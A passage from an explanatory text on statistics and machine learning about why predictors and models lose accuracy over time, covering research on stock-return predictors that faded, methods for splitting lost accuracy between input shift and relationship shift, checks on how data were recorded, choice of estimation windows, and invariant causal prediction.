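The accounting ratios also include predictors that really worked and then faded. Chen and colleagues took the 20 kinds of ratio with the strongest results in 1963–80, including growth in a company's assets and debts. On average, the returns from these ratios were as high in 1981–2004 as in 1963–80, but after 2004 they were only about 40% as high. Choosing the ratios for their strong results up to 1980 can't explain a decline that began 24 years later.

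A regression on the published predictors supports the same conclusion. When Chen and colleagues allow for a separate drop after 2004, that drop equals about 60% of the original return, and no fall remains at the end of the original sample for predictors that the original papers did not attribute to risk. The estimate of the fall at the end of the sample is imprecise, and is consistent with a fall of up to about 28%. Still, the regression suggests that many of these predictors were real and faded around the same time, perhaps because the internet made information and trading cheaper. It gives less support to the idea that each one faded because of its own publication.

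*Why and how systematic strategies decay* looks for features that predict the decline in a published strategy's Sharpe ratio, which is its average excess return divided by the volatility of its returns. It finds that publication year alone explains 30% of the variation in decline, and that the decline grows by five percentage points with each later year of publication. This fits both more intensive searching by researchers and increased trading. Other important variables, including the number of operations needed to calculate the predictor, relate directly to overfitting.

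### Does a good theory protect a predictor?

Many economists expected predictors with a theoretical explanation to last longer. If some stocks earn more because they are riskier, publicizing this gives investors no reason to buy so many of them that the extra return disappears. But if the extra return comes from investors' mistakes, publicity should help to eliminate it.

Chen and colleagues classified the explanations that the original papers gave for 199 predictors. They classed only 36 as based on risk and 117 as based on pricing mistakes, and found no clear position for the other 46. The risk-based predictors lost about 71% of their original returns, compared with 42% for the rest. The difference is only marginally significant, but the decline in the risk-based group is far too large to be chance.

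Predictors backed by a mathematical model weren't more reliable either. Only 25 predictors had one, and the six with the most elaborate models, which the researchers had calibrated to match economic data, performed worst on average. One of the six, based on companies' real estate holdings, earned 0.01% a month from 2005, when the original sample ended, to 2022. Six cases are too few to conclude that a rigorous model makes a predictor less reliable, but they don't suggest that it makes one more reliable.

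Being well known did little to help a predictor keep working. The ratio of a company's book value to its market value, one of the best-known predictors, earned 0.62% a month after its original sample, while mechanically chosen ratios with similar original results averaged 0.69%. Momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning, earned 0.66%, compared with 0.48% for its matched ratios.

Given these results, an analyst should check a predictor with a convincing explanation as carefully as one without. The results cover research published between 1973 and 2016, and they don't show that theory is useless in other fields. They also don't show that searching any kind of data will find predictors that work, since the stock abbreviations predicted nothing.

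### When forecasters use up a predictor

Timmermann's *Elusive Return Predictability* (2008) describes a life cycle for methods of forecasting stock returns. A method works while few investors know about it. Its record then attracts more investors, and their trading removes the pattern it relied on. He calls this "creative self-destruction".

Suppose a share costs £100, a predictor implies that it will be worth £102 in a month, and investors normally require a return of 0.5% over that month. Once enough investors trust the predictor, they bid today's price up to about £101.50. The forecast of £102 may still be correct, but anyone who buys at the new price earns only the normal return. The buying also gives existing owners an immediate gain, so a predictor can look unusually good just before it stops working. Weather forecasts don't have this problem, because acting on them doesn't change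 the weather.

Timmermann applied several forecasting methods to US stock returns from 1970 to 2005. Most performed poorly most of the time, with short periods of modest success. His account predicts this pattern, but a search through several methods and many periods will also find short successes by chance. He acknowledges that the stock-trading rules mentioned earlier may have stopped working after publication because they had fitted the past only by chance.

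Timing can help tell the two apart. If a predictor was selected because of luck in the original sample, its performance should fall as soon as that sample ends, and then fall no further. If people adapted to the predictor, its performance should fall as more of them learn about it. McLean and Pontiff found no average fall in returns in the first year after the original sample. Monthly returns were then more than 0.2 percentage points lower until two years after publication, and about 0.4 points lower in the third and fourth years after publication. This looks more like adaptation than selection, although they caution that estimates for such short periods are imprecise.

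If people adapt to a predictor, their behaviour should also change. McLean and Pontiff found that trading in the stocks each predictor picked out rose after publication. Short selling also shifted toward the stocks with low predicted returns, and a predictor's returns began to move more closely with those of other published predictors. Selection doesn't explain any of these changes. But the increase in trading doesn't prove that trading caused the decline, and Chen and colleagues' unpublished ratios declined by about as much.

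Some patterns that seem to support adaptation fit selection equally well. Predictors with the highest original returns declined most, which would happen if investors put the most money into them, but also if those predictors had been the luckiest. McLean and Pontiff found higher returns after publication for predictors concentrated in stocks that are risky or expensive to trade, where investors would find it harder to remove a pattern. This is better evidence for adaptation, but those predictors mostly had higher returns before publication too.

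### Calculating the fall to expect

Before looking for causes of a predictor's decline, an analyst should calculate how much decline to expect from selection alone. This requires a record of every predictor tried, including the failures, because the spread of all the estimates shows how much of their variation is real.

Suppose an analyst estimated the correlations of 200 predictors, each with a standard error of 0.05, and the estimates average zero with a standard deviation of 0.07. Their variance is 0.0049, of which sampling error accounts for 0.05², or 0.0025. The remaining 0.0024 is an estimate of τ², so the analyst should multiply each estimate by 0.0024/0.0049, or 0.49. A predictor with an estimate of 0.14 should have a correlation of about 0.07 in the next era if nothing changes.

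If the correlation in the next era is 0.02, it is only 0.05 below the expected 0.07, even though it fell from 0.14. The standard error of that shortfall is about 0.06, which combines the uncertainty about the true correlation with the sampling error in the new era, so there is no good evidence that this predictor faded. An average shortfall of 0.05 across 20 independent predictors would be more than three standard errors, and the analyst could conclude that the group had weakened.

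The calculation assumes that the true effects roughly follow a normal distribution. If most candidates are worthless and a few are strong, the same factor shrinks the strong ones too much and the worthless ones too little. In that case, the analyst can simulate the search with a more realistic mixture of effects.

When nobody recorded the failures, as with most published research, the analyst can use Chen and colleagues' comparison. They matched each published predictor with mechanically generated ones that had similar average returns and t-statistics in the original sample. If the predictor's performance falls much further than that of its matches, something specific to it may have changed. A fall of the same size in both doesn't prove that selection was the cause, because any general change in the period would also affect the matches.

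It is safer to choose predictors in one era, measure them in a second era that played no part in the choice, and look for fading by comparing a third era with the second. McLean and Pontiff's regression estimates imply an average monthly return of 0.432% in the second era and 0.245% after publication, a fall of 43% that selection in the original sample can't explain.

The reserved era works only if the analyst keeps every chosen predictor, including those that do badly in that era. If the analyst applies the 0.10 cutoff again in the second era to predictors with a true correlation of 0.05, the second-era estimates for the predictors that pass will average 0.126, and the third era will show the same false 60% fall.

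## Finding out which relationship changed

After finding that a model has become less accurate, an analyst needs to find out why. Input shift may be giving the frozen model more of the cases it always predicted badly, or relationship shift may be causing more errors on the same kinds of case. Both often happen at once, so the analyst has to work out how much of the lost accuracy comes from each.

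### A calculation with two groups

Suppose a bank's model predicts which borrowers will default, and the bank divides its borrowers into groups A and B.

| | Share before | Error before | Share after | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Group B | 20% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| All borrowers | 100% | 14% | 100% | 25% |

The total error has risen by 11 percentage points. To separate the effect of the new mix of borrowers from that of the new error rates, the analyst changes one at a time. With the new mix and the old error rates, the total would be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%, so the mix accounts for 6 points. Raising group B's error rate from 30% to 40% adds the other 5 points.

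The split is different if the error rates are changed first. With the old mix and the new error rates, the total would be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%, so the relationship accounts for only 2 points of the increase and the mix for 9. The 3 points that shift from the relationship to the mix are the 30-point growth in group B's share of borrowers multiplied by the 10-point rise in its error rate. They result from both changes together, so they can't be assigned to either one by arithmetic alone.

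The right order depends on what the analyst wants to know. Changing the mix first shows how much the new relationship costs the bank with its present borrowers, which is useful when deciding whether to repair the model. Changing the relationship first shows what it would have cost if the bank had kept its old borrowers. Some procedures fix the order in advance. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), on credit scoring, tests for a change in the composition of the borrowers, then for input shift, and attributes whatever remains to the model's own degradation. In such a procedure, the remainder also includes anything the earlier steps missed.

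Comparing errors by group can miss a change in the mix of borrowers within a group. Suppose the model has an error of 20% on a group's salaried borrowers and 40% on its self-employed borrowers. If half the group was self-employed before and all of it is now, the group's error rises from 30% to 40%, even though the model does as well as before on each kind of borrower. An analyst would call this an input shift if the data recorded self-employment, and a relationship shift otherwise.

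The bank would also not necessarily regain those 5 points by refitting the model. In the earlier regression example, the squared error rose from 1 to 1.36 because the coefficient fell from 1 to 0.4. The error would have risen by the same amount if the noise variance had instead increased from 1 to 1.36. Both are changes in P(Y | X), so a decomposition counts both as relationship shift, but refitting repairs only the change in the coefficient. Comparing the frozen model with a refitted one on the new data shows which change happened.

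### Comparing only the inputs that both periods share

The calculation worked because both groups existed in both periods. Suppose the bank starts lending to group C, which it has never served, and the model's error on that group is 45%. The old data can't show whether the error would have been lower in the past. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows formally that when the two periods' inputs don't cover the same range, the usual measure of relationship shift is ill-defined, and no amount of data is enough to estimate it.

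*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) warns that a model fitted to one period can have a large error on another period's data even when the relationship hasn't changed, because the model has to extrapolate beyond its training data. Treating such an error as evidence of a changed relationship therefore confuses the two kinds of shift. For example, a line fitted to the curve y = x² from an earlier section, using inputs between 0 and 1, predicts 1.33 at x = 1.5, where the true value is 2.25, although the curve never changed.

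The paper's alternative is to measure how well the inputs alone identify the period a case came from, and how much adding the outcome improves that identification. In the umbrella kiosk's wet year, adding sales doesn't help, because the kiosk sold 40 umbrellas on every rainy day in both periods. After the rival opens, the weather alone doesn't help identify the period, since it rains as often as before. But a rainy day with sales of 15 can only come from the new period. This method detects a relationship shift but doesn't measure how much the shift harms the model.

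Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a method called DISDE that does measure the harm. It compares the model's errors in the two periods on a shared distribution of inputs, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x in the old and new periods, the shared distribution is

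s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

For the bank, this gives 0.8 × 0.5/1.3 = 0.308 for group A and 0.2 × 0.5/0.7 = 0.143 for group B. Rescaled to add up to 1, the shares are 68% and 32%. The method then moves from the old period to the new one in three steps:

| Step | Total error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Old borrowers, old error rates | 14.0% | – |
| Shared mix, old error rates | 16.3% | +2.3 |
| Shared mix, new error rates | 19.5% | +3.2 |
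| New borrowers, new error rates | 25.0% | +5.5 |

The middle change, 3.2 points, is the damage from the relationship shift, and the other two are damage from input shift. Other definitions of the shared distribution are also reasonable. Using the smaller of p(x) and q(x) would put the damage from the relationship shift at 2.9 points. Cai and colleagues found that their qualitative conclusions were not very sensitive to this choice.

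With dozens of predictors, few cases have exact matches in the other period, so an analyst can't calculate the frequencies directly. Instead, the analyst pools the old and new cases and trains a classifier to predict from the inputs which period each case came from. With equal numbers of old and new cases, each old case gets a weight equal to the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new case gets the probability that it is old. (A simple correction handles unequal numbers.) Cases that clearly belong to one period get almost no weight. The analyst then subtracts the weighted average error of the old cases from that of the new cases to estimate how much error the relationship shift added.

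This weighting is more stable than making the old data resemble the new data directly. The direct method would give an old case with a 99% probability of being new a weight of 99 instead of 0.99, and a few such cases could dominate the result. Measuring the old error on cases that the model wasn't trained on is also important, since overfitting would otherwise look like damage from a shift.

Cai and colleagues tried the method on 2018 census data. They trained a model in West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job, then applied it to Maryland, where its accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The method attributed 6.3 points of the fall to the relationship, with a standard error of about 1 point, and only 2.1 points to the two input-shift terms together. The researchers had caused the change in the relationship themselves by leaving education out of the predictors. People in Maryland tend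 to be more educated, so people with the same recorded predictors had different chances of being employed in the two states. When they added education and trained a new model, still only on West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%. As with group B's unrecorded self-employment, the method correctly found that the relationship between the recorded predictors and the outcome had changed, but guessing that education was missing took knowledge of the subject.

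In a second experiment, the training data contained nobody over 25, and the model then had to predict employment for the whole population. The method attributed 17.2 points of the loss to inputs that were rare or absent in training and essentially none to a change in the relationship between the inputs and employment. The second result covers only the young people found in both datasets, so it doesn't show whether the relationship was the same for older people. Collecting data from all ages raised the accuracy from 66% to 73%.

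When the training data merely contained too many young people, the rare-input term fell to 5.2 points, and the first input-shift term, which reflects a larger share of difficult but familiar cases, rose from 0.2 to 2.0. Giving the older people in the training data more weight was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. The rare-input term was still the larger of the two, even though Cai and colleagues associate it with a need for new data, so its size is only a rough guide to the remedy. They also describe the division between the two terms as somewhat arbitrary.

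Reweighting helps when the mix of inputs has shifted, but not when the relationship between inputs and outcome has changed. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) applies this distinction to market research in which a language model simulates consumers. If the simulated panel has too many young urban shoppers, a company can correct the forecast by giving them less weight. If the simulated responses also overstate how much real young urban shoppers would buy, reweighting won't correct that error.

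The division between changes in the inputs and changes in the relationship also depends on how the analyst represents the inputs. Cai and colleagues compared two neural networks that classified land use in satellite images. Both were trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. The second used a technique called DANN, which trains the network to make its representations of old and new images hard to tell apart.

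| Part of the loss in accuracy | Standard training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Input shift, familiar images | 2.8 points | 0.3 points |
| Relationship shift | 0.0 points | 5.3 points |
| Input shift, rare images | 4.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Total | 7.4 points | 7.0 points |

DANN removed most of the input shift, as intended, but created a relationship shift, because images that the network now represented similarly had different correct labels in the two periods. As a result, the second network was no more accurate than the first on the new images. A developer who checked only whether the old and new inputs looked similar would have thought that DANN had worked.

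### Averaging over every order

DISDE separates the inputs as a whole from the relationship as a whole. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) divides the drop in performance more finely, and handles the problem of order with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. Each participant receives the amount they add when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. Here the participants are the parts of the data distribution that may have changed.

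In the bank example, two parts can change in two orders. The mix added 6 points when it changed first and 9 when it changed second, so its share is the average, 7.5. The relationship added 2 points when it changed first and 5 when it changed second, so its share is 3.5.

| Method | Mix of borrowers | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Mix first | 6 | 5 |
| Relationship first | 9 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 7.5 | 3.5 |
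| DISDE | 7.8 | 3.2 |

All four rows add up to 11, and none is wrong. Averaging treats the two changes equally, but this is a convention for dividing the 3 disputed points and doesn't show what caused them.

Shapley values can attribute part of an error increase to a change that would have been harmless on its own. Suppose a frozen model forecasts y as x, which was correct until the coefficient fell from 1 to 0.4. In the same period, the mean of x moved from 0 to 1, while its variance stayed at 1. The extra squared error is 0.6² times the average of x², or 0.36 × 2 = 0.72. The input shift alone would have added no error, because the old model was right for every input, and the coefficient change alone would have added 0.36. The input shift therefore adds 0 if it is applied first and 0.36 if it is applied second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.18. The coefficient change accounts for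 the remaining 0.54.

To go beyond two parts, Zhang and colleagues need a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The graph determines how to split the joint distribution. If age affects blood pressure, and both affect a patient's risk of death, the split is

P(age) · P(blood pressure | age) · P(death | age, blood pressure)

Suppose a new hospital has older patients but is otherwise the same. The overall distribution of blood pressure will change too, because older people tend to have higher blood pressure. An analyst who examined each variable separately would find two changes and might blame both. With the graph, the analyst can see that blood pressure at any given age has not changed, and can attribute all the damage to the shift in patients' ages.

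The method then estimates the model's error for every combination of old and new parts by reweighting the old cases, again using classifiers that distinguish the two periods. Three parts have 8 combinations and ten have 1,024, so larger graphs require approximations. The analyst must know the graph and have data on every variable in it. The parts must also be able to change independently, and the new data can't contain values that never occurred in the old data. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately used a wrong graph in a simulation, the method attributed some of the change in error to parts that had not changed.

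They tested the method on a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on data from four hospitals in the US Midwest and applied it to four in the South, with only 250 Southern patients available. Because earlier work had found little loss of accuracy between these regions, they created a shift by removing many older patients from the Midwestern data. The Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this increase, or 29.5%, to age.

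They then added older Midwestern patients to the training data and trained a new model, which reduced the loss of accuracy between the regions by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the 250 Southern patients or on both datasets together. The improvement need not match the 29.5% in the attribution, because the attribution describes what happened to the old model and retraining produces a new one with different weaknesses.

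### Which cases suffer, and which variable explains it

A model's average error can change little even when its error for a minority rises sharply. If the error rises by 30 points for a tenth of patients and falls by 1 point for everyone else, the average rises by only 2.1 points. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, present SHIFT, a method that looks for such a group and then for the variables responsible. Its hypothesis tests give yes-or-no answers, which require less data than estimating exactly how much each variable contributed.

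The user first sets a minimum group size, such as 5% of cases, and a tolerated fall in accuracy, such as 5 points. SHIFT then runs two first-stage tests, one for input shift and then one for relationship shift, following the same order as the bank's calculation with the mix first. The null hypothesis of each test is that no group of at least the minimum size has lost more than the tolerated accuracy because of that kind of shift. Rejecting it means that at least one group has.

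There are so many possible groups that some will look badly affected just by chance. So SHIFT uses part of the data to find the group that seems worst affected, then tests that group on the rest. In one simulation, the relationship changed for only 7.8% of cases and overall accuracy fell by 0.5 points. SHIFT detected the change in 56% of the simulated datasets, compared with 26% and 6% for two standard tests.

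If a first-stage test rejects, the second stage tests whether a change involving only a few named variables would explain the damage. For a relationship shift, SHIFT fits a new forecast of the outcome using only the named variables and each case's risk under the old relationship. If the number of previous hospital visits fully explains the damage, this forecast should predict the model's new errors in every group. For an input shift, SHIFT gives the named variables their new distribution but keeps the old distribution of the other variables given the named ones. The null hypothesis is now that the named variables explain the damage, to within the tolerance, in every group of at least the minimum size.

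Singh and colleagues simulated a binary outcome that depended on four variables, with 8,000 cases in each period. The first variable's coefficient fell from 0.8 to 0.2 and the second's from 0.5 to 0.4, while the other two stayed the same. The frozen model's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.9%. With a tolerance of 5 points, SHIFT flagged only the first variable. A regression that tested whether each coefficient had changed correctly flagged the first two, but the change in the second had reduced accuracy too little to matter.

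SHIFT flags a variable when its second-stage test fails to reject, the opposite of the usual practice. If the true explanation is among the candidates, the method therefore wrongly discards it only about 5% of the time in large samples. But tests on small samples rarely reject anything, so SHIFT flags more variables when there is less data.

Suppose a wrong candidate leaves 5 percentage points more damage unexplained than the tolerance allows, in a group where the model's error is about 25%. With 100 test cases in the group, the standard error is about 4.3 points, and the test rejects the candidate only 31% of the time. If there were ten such candidates, about seven would stay on the list. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error is 1.4 points, and the test rejects each wrong candidate 98% of the time. These figures are optimistic because they leave out the uncertainty in the models that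 SHIFT fits along the way. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can flag more variables than necessary, and they recommend a minimum group size of at least 100 cases. If a group makes up 5% of the data, that requires at least 2,000 cases in total. A flagged variable is one that the data haven't ruled out, and a long list usually means there are too few data to choose between the candidates.

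Singh and colleagues also examined a model that predicted whether patients with heart failure would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. It was trained at an academic hospital, and its accuracy was 6.1 points lower at a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. The data included 7,468 cases from the academic hospital and 6,515 from the safety-net hospital. The first-stage tests found that both kinds of shift had reduced the model's performance. In one affected group, which made up 41.8% of the safety-net patients, accuracy had fallen by 15.4 points.

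The number of emergency department visits looked like the main source of both kinds of shift. Singh and colleagues checked how the data had been extracted and found that the two hospitals' figures for these visits came from different procedures. A medical explanation had also been plausible, because patients of safety-net hospitals often use emergency departments for different reasons. After Singh and colleagues corrected the discrepancy, the test for damage from input shift was no longer significant. The mistake probably did so much harm because the model relied on this predictor more than any other, with an average attribution about twice that of the next one.

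### Checking the records first

The readmission case shows why an analyst should check how the data were recorded before decomposing the shift. A change in recording usually produces both kinds of shift. Suppose one hospital counts emergency visits over the past year and another counts them over the past six months. A patient with four visits in a year may have a 2 in the second hospital's records, so low counts are more common there, which is an input shift. Patients with a recorded 2 are also sicker there than at the first hospital, which is a relationship shift. Refitting the model would partly hide the problem until someone corrected the field.

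A change of units is the easiest to recognize. If a predictor arrives in centimetres instead of inches, its values become 2.54 times as large, and a refitted coefficient falls from 1 to 0.39. Earlier examples treated nearly the same fall, to 0.4, as a weakening relationship. But a change of units doesn't affect the correlation between the predictor and the outcome, whereas a real weakening lowers it unless the noise or the spread of the predictor changes too. A ratio close to 12, 100 or 1,000 between the predictor's old and new averages also suggests a change of units, such as a switch between monthly and yearly figures or between pounds and pence.

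Codes for categories can change too. If 1 used to mean employed and 0 unemployed, and a new system reverses the codes, the refitted coefficient will keep its size but change its sign. The analyst should compare the list of codes and the share of cases with each code before and after the change, and read the documentation for both versions.

Missing values cause large errors when a system stores them as ordinary numbers. Suppose a model forecasts spending directly from income, which averages £50,000 with a standard deviation of £10,000, and a new system records missing incomes as zero. If this happens in 10% of cases, the squared error rises by 0.1 × (50² + 10²) = 260, measured in thousands of pounds squared. Ignoring income and forecasting the average for everyone would have raised it by only 100. The analyst should track the share of missing values in every field, along with its most common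 value, because a sudden increase in cases at 0, −1 or 999 rarely reflects real values.

A new data supplier may measure the same thing less accurately. If the predictor has a variance of 1 and the new supplier adds independent random errors with a variance of 0.5, a refitted coefficient falls from 1 to 1/1.5, or 0.67, even though the outcome depends on the true quantity as much as before. The best check is to buy data from both suppliers for a few months and compare their figures for the same cases. If the old supplier has gone, the new one may have figures for past periods to compare with the old records.

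The outcome needs the same scrutiny as the predictors. If a bank starts counting a loan as in default after 60 days without payment instead of 90, recorded defaults will rise among borrowers of every kind, and the model will seem wrong for all of them. Applying the new definition to old loans shows how much of the rise comes from the definition. Recent loans have also had less time to default, so the bank should compare old and recent loans at the same age.

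Changes in how data is recorded tend to begin on a single day and affect every case from one source. An analyst can therefore find many of them by plotting each field's average, spread and share of missing values by week, and marking the dates of software updates and new contracts. A sudden jump gives the analyst a date to ask about, but it doesn't prove that the recording changed, because a new law can also take effect overnight.

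### What the data cannot decide

Even with perfect records, a decomposition shows which distributions changed but not why. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have flu, and fever occurs in 60% of those with flu and 10% of the others. A model that estimates the chance of flu from fever learns that 40% of patients with a fever have flu. Then an epidemic raises the share of patients with flu to 30%, while flu causes fever as often as before. Now 72% of patients with a fever have flu.

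If an analyst splits the data into P(fever) and P(flu | fever), both turn out to have changed. When the change in inputs is counted first, 17% of the rise in the model's mean squared error comes from more patients having fevers, and 83% from the changed relationship between fever and flu. If the analyst instead splits the same data into P(flu) and P(fever | flu), only P(flu) has changed, so it accounts for the entire rise. Both splits fit the data perfectly, but the second is more useful because flu causes fever and not the reverse. It also makes the model easier to repair, since the clinic only has to update one number, the share of patients with flu.

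Zhang and colleagues use a similar pair of examples to justify requiring a causal graph, and note that analysts generally can't learn the direction of cause and effect from observational data alone. The data can still hint at the direction. In the clinic, one split has a single change and the other has two that fit together exactly, which would be a strange coincidence if fever caused flu. But this reasoning assumes that causes tend to change separately, which is itself a causal assumption. That assumption fails when, for example, a new policy changes both who comes to the clinic and how doctors treat them.

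A correct graph of the recorded variables is also not enough if an important variable is missing from the data. In the employment example, an unrecorded difference in education looked the same as a difference in how the two states' employers treated similar people. With Google Flu Trends, alarming news and Google's new search suggestions would have changed the relationship between searches and flu in the same way, so no decomposition of searches and doctor visits could have separated their effects. Google could have separated them by turning off the suggestions for a random sample of users and comparing how often those users and other users searched for flu.

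## Refitting, dropping or selecting predictors for stability

Once an analyst has ruled out a change in recording, the choice of response to a weakened predictor depends mostly on how much it has weakened and how many cases have arrived since.

| Option | Findings that favour it |
|---|---|
| Keep the model as it is | The change is tiny, or there is good reason to expect it to pass |
| Refit on all data | The change is small and few cases have arrived since |
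| Refit on recent data only | The change is large, or many cases have arrived since |
| Refit with less weight on old data | The date and rough size of the change are known |
| Average forecasts from several windows | The date and size of the change are unclear |
| Shrink the coefficient toward zero | The coefficient varies between eras, and there are too few eras to estimate its average well |
| Drop the predictor | A refitted model does no better with it than without it, on data that played no part in choosing it |

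A team that can't refit its model soon should also stop using the predictor if the true coefficient has fallen below half the model's.

### How much old data to use

Suppose a predictor's slope changes by 0.2 after 100 old observations, and the predictor and the noise both have variance 1. With n new observations, an analyst who uses only those gets an unbiased estimate of the new slope, with a squared error of about 1/n. Pooling old and new data makes the estimate less noisy but biases it toward the old slope. Its expected squared error is about

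0.2² × [100/(100 + n)]² + 1/(100 + n)

With 20 new observations, the mean squared error of the pooled slope is 0.028 + 0.008 = 0.036, compared with 0.050 for the slope fitted to the new data alone. With 60, it is 0.022, compared with 0.017. Pooling is therefore better at first and worse later. Because the predictor has variance 1, errors in the slope add these same amounts to the mean squared error of the forecasts.

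Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, used this trade-off to argue against the standard practice of discarding all data from before a break. Their exact formula for normally distributed data gives nearly the same results, 0.036 against 0.056 with 20 new observations and 0.022 against 0.017 with 60. They show that old data are more useful when the change is small, when there are few new observations, and when the noise increased at the break, which makes the old observations more precise than the new ones. Their proofs assume that the predictor is unrelated to past and future noise, which fails, for example, when the predictor is last month's value of the outcome.

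According to the approximate formula, pooling is better if the true change is smaller than one standard error of the difference between the old and new estimates. That standard error is √(1/100 + 1/n), which is 0.24 with 20 new observations, falls below 0.2 after 33, and is 0.16 with 60. For the larger change in earlier examples, from 1 to 0.4, the analyst should stop pooling after three new observations.

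Significance tests use a higher threshold, about two standard errors. With 100 old observations, a change of 0.2 reaches 1.96 standard errors only after about 2,400 new observations. An analyst who waits for a significant result before discarding the old data will usually wait much too long.

There are also options between using all the old data and using none.

| Data used to estimate the new slope | Squared error, 20 new | Squared error, 60 new |
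|---|---|---|
| All old and new observations | 0.036 | 0.022 |
| New observations only | 0.050 | 0.017 |
| New observations and the best number of old ones (33 or 16) | 0.034 | 0.015 |
| All observations, with each old one counting one-fifth | 0.025 | 0.013 |

Giving the old observations less weight works best in both cases. In *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, Anatolyev and Kitov (2007) developed a method that gives each interval between breaks its own weight, and found in simulations that it reduced forecast errors. But the weight of one-fifth assumes we know that the slope changed by exactly 0.2. With 20 new observations, an estimate of the change has a standard error of 0.24, larger than the change, so an analyst who had to estimate it would gain less than the gain shown in the table.

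### Choosing a window from the data

An analyst who doesn't know the size of the change can choose a window by holding out the most recent observations, estimating the model from several starting dates, and keeping the window that forecasts the held-out data best. Pesaran and Timmermann expect this to work well when the break is large and clear. They recommend a window with at least two or three times as many observations as the model has parameters. The analyst should then refit the chosen model with the held-out observations included, to avoid the training lag that Cai and Ye found reduces accuracy.

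*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) instead tests a long window against a shorter, more recent one. Suppose an analyst is estimating an average from 500 observations and suspects a change halfway through. The method calculates how much the mean squared error on the last 250 observations increases when it uses the average of all 500 instead of the average of those 250. This increase equals a quarter of the squared difference between the two halves' averages. If the observations have variance 1, the increase is about 0.002 from noise alone and about 0.012 with a real shift of 0.2. The method uses the shorter window if the increase exceeds a threshold.

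The window of past data used to refit a model can greatly affect its forecast accuracy. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) simulated forecasts from regressions on a few factors that summarize many predictors. When the relationships changed, selecting the window reduced the root mean squared error, measured relative to a benchmark, by at least 0.28 compared with using the full sample. For monthly US inflation, *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) found that rolling windows of 120 to 240 months were a good compromise between noisy estimates and outdated data.

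A short window can also leave out conditions that later return. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) notes that this happened in the financial crisis, when forecasters' short windows contained no earlier turbulence. It suggests that the full sample may be best for deciding which predictors to include, even if a shorter window is better for estimating their coefficients. It also concludes that there seems to be no fully satisfactory way to choose the window.

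### Averaging over windows

A forecaster can avoid choosing a single estimation window by estimating the same model on many windows and averaging the forecasts. Recent observations then get the most weight because they are in every window, while the oldest are only in the longest. Stock and Watson's averages, described earlier, combined forecasts from different predictors instead of different windows.

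Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, calculated how averaging forecasts affects accuracy for a series of 100 observations whose mean may have shifted. They compared a forecast from all 100 observations with the average of the forecasts from every window between the last 5 observations and the full 100. With a noise variance of 1, averaging increases the mean squared error by only 0.008 if the mean hasn't shifted. If the mean jumped by one standard deviation ten observations before the end, averaging reduces the mean squared error from 1.82 to 1.51.

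A forecaster who knew the date of that jump would do much better using only the ten observations since then, with an error of 1.10. But forecasters usually have to estimate the date. In simulations with the break again ten observations before the end, averaging beat using only data after the estimated break by about 0.16 when the jump was 0.4 standard deviations, but was worse by 0.24 when the jump was a full standard deviation. Averaging is therefore best for small and moderate changes, which are also the hardest to date.

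Pesaran and Pick then forecast weekly returns on futures for 20 stock market indices. Averaging had the lowest average root mean squared error of the methods they compared, but many of the differences weren't statistically significant.

### Invariant causal prediction

Refitting deals with a change after it has happened. A more ambitious approach is to choose predictors whose relationship with the outcome is unlikely to change. A model that uses all the direct causes of an outcome should keep working when other things change, as long as the outcome still responds to those causes in the same way. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, reverse this reasoning and look for causes by testing which models stay the same across eras.

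Suppose rain makes people buy umbrellas from the kiosk, and the buyers throw the wrappers into a nearby bin. Both rain and the number of wrappers predict sales, but only rain causes them. After rescaling, sales equal rain plus noise with variance 1, and wrappers equal sales plus litter from elsewhere. In the first era, rain and the other litter both have variance 1. In the second, rain has variance 2 because the weather is more changeable, and the other litter has variance 4 because a new shop shares the bin.

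| Predictors in the regression | Coefficients, era 1 | Coefficients, era 2 | Error variance, era 1 | Error variance, era 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 3 |
| Rain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrappers | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 1.71 |
| Rain and wrappers | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Only the regression on rain has the same coefficient and error variance in both eras. Invariant causal prediction runs this comparison for every possible set of predictors, including the empty set. In one version, it fits a regression to all eras but one, forecasts the remaining era, and uses a Chow test to check whether the errors are larger than chance would explain. It repeats this for each era, corrects for the number of eras, and rejects the set if any era fails. It then selects only the predictors that appear in every accepted set.

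At the 5% level, the method has at least a 95% chance of returning only true causes. This is because the test wrongly rejects the set of true causes at most 5% of the time, and when it accepts that set, the intersection of the accepted sets can't contain anything else. Testing many sets requires no correction, because wrongly accepting another set can only make the intersection smaller.

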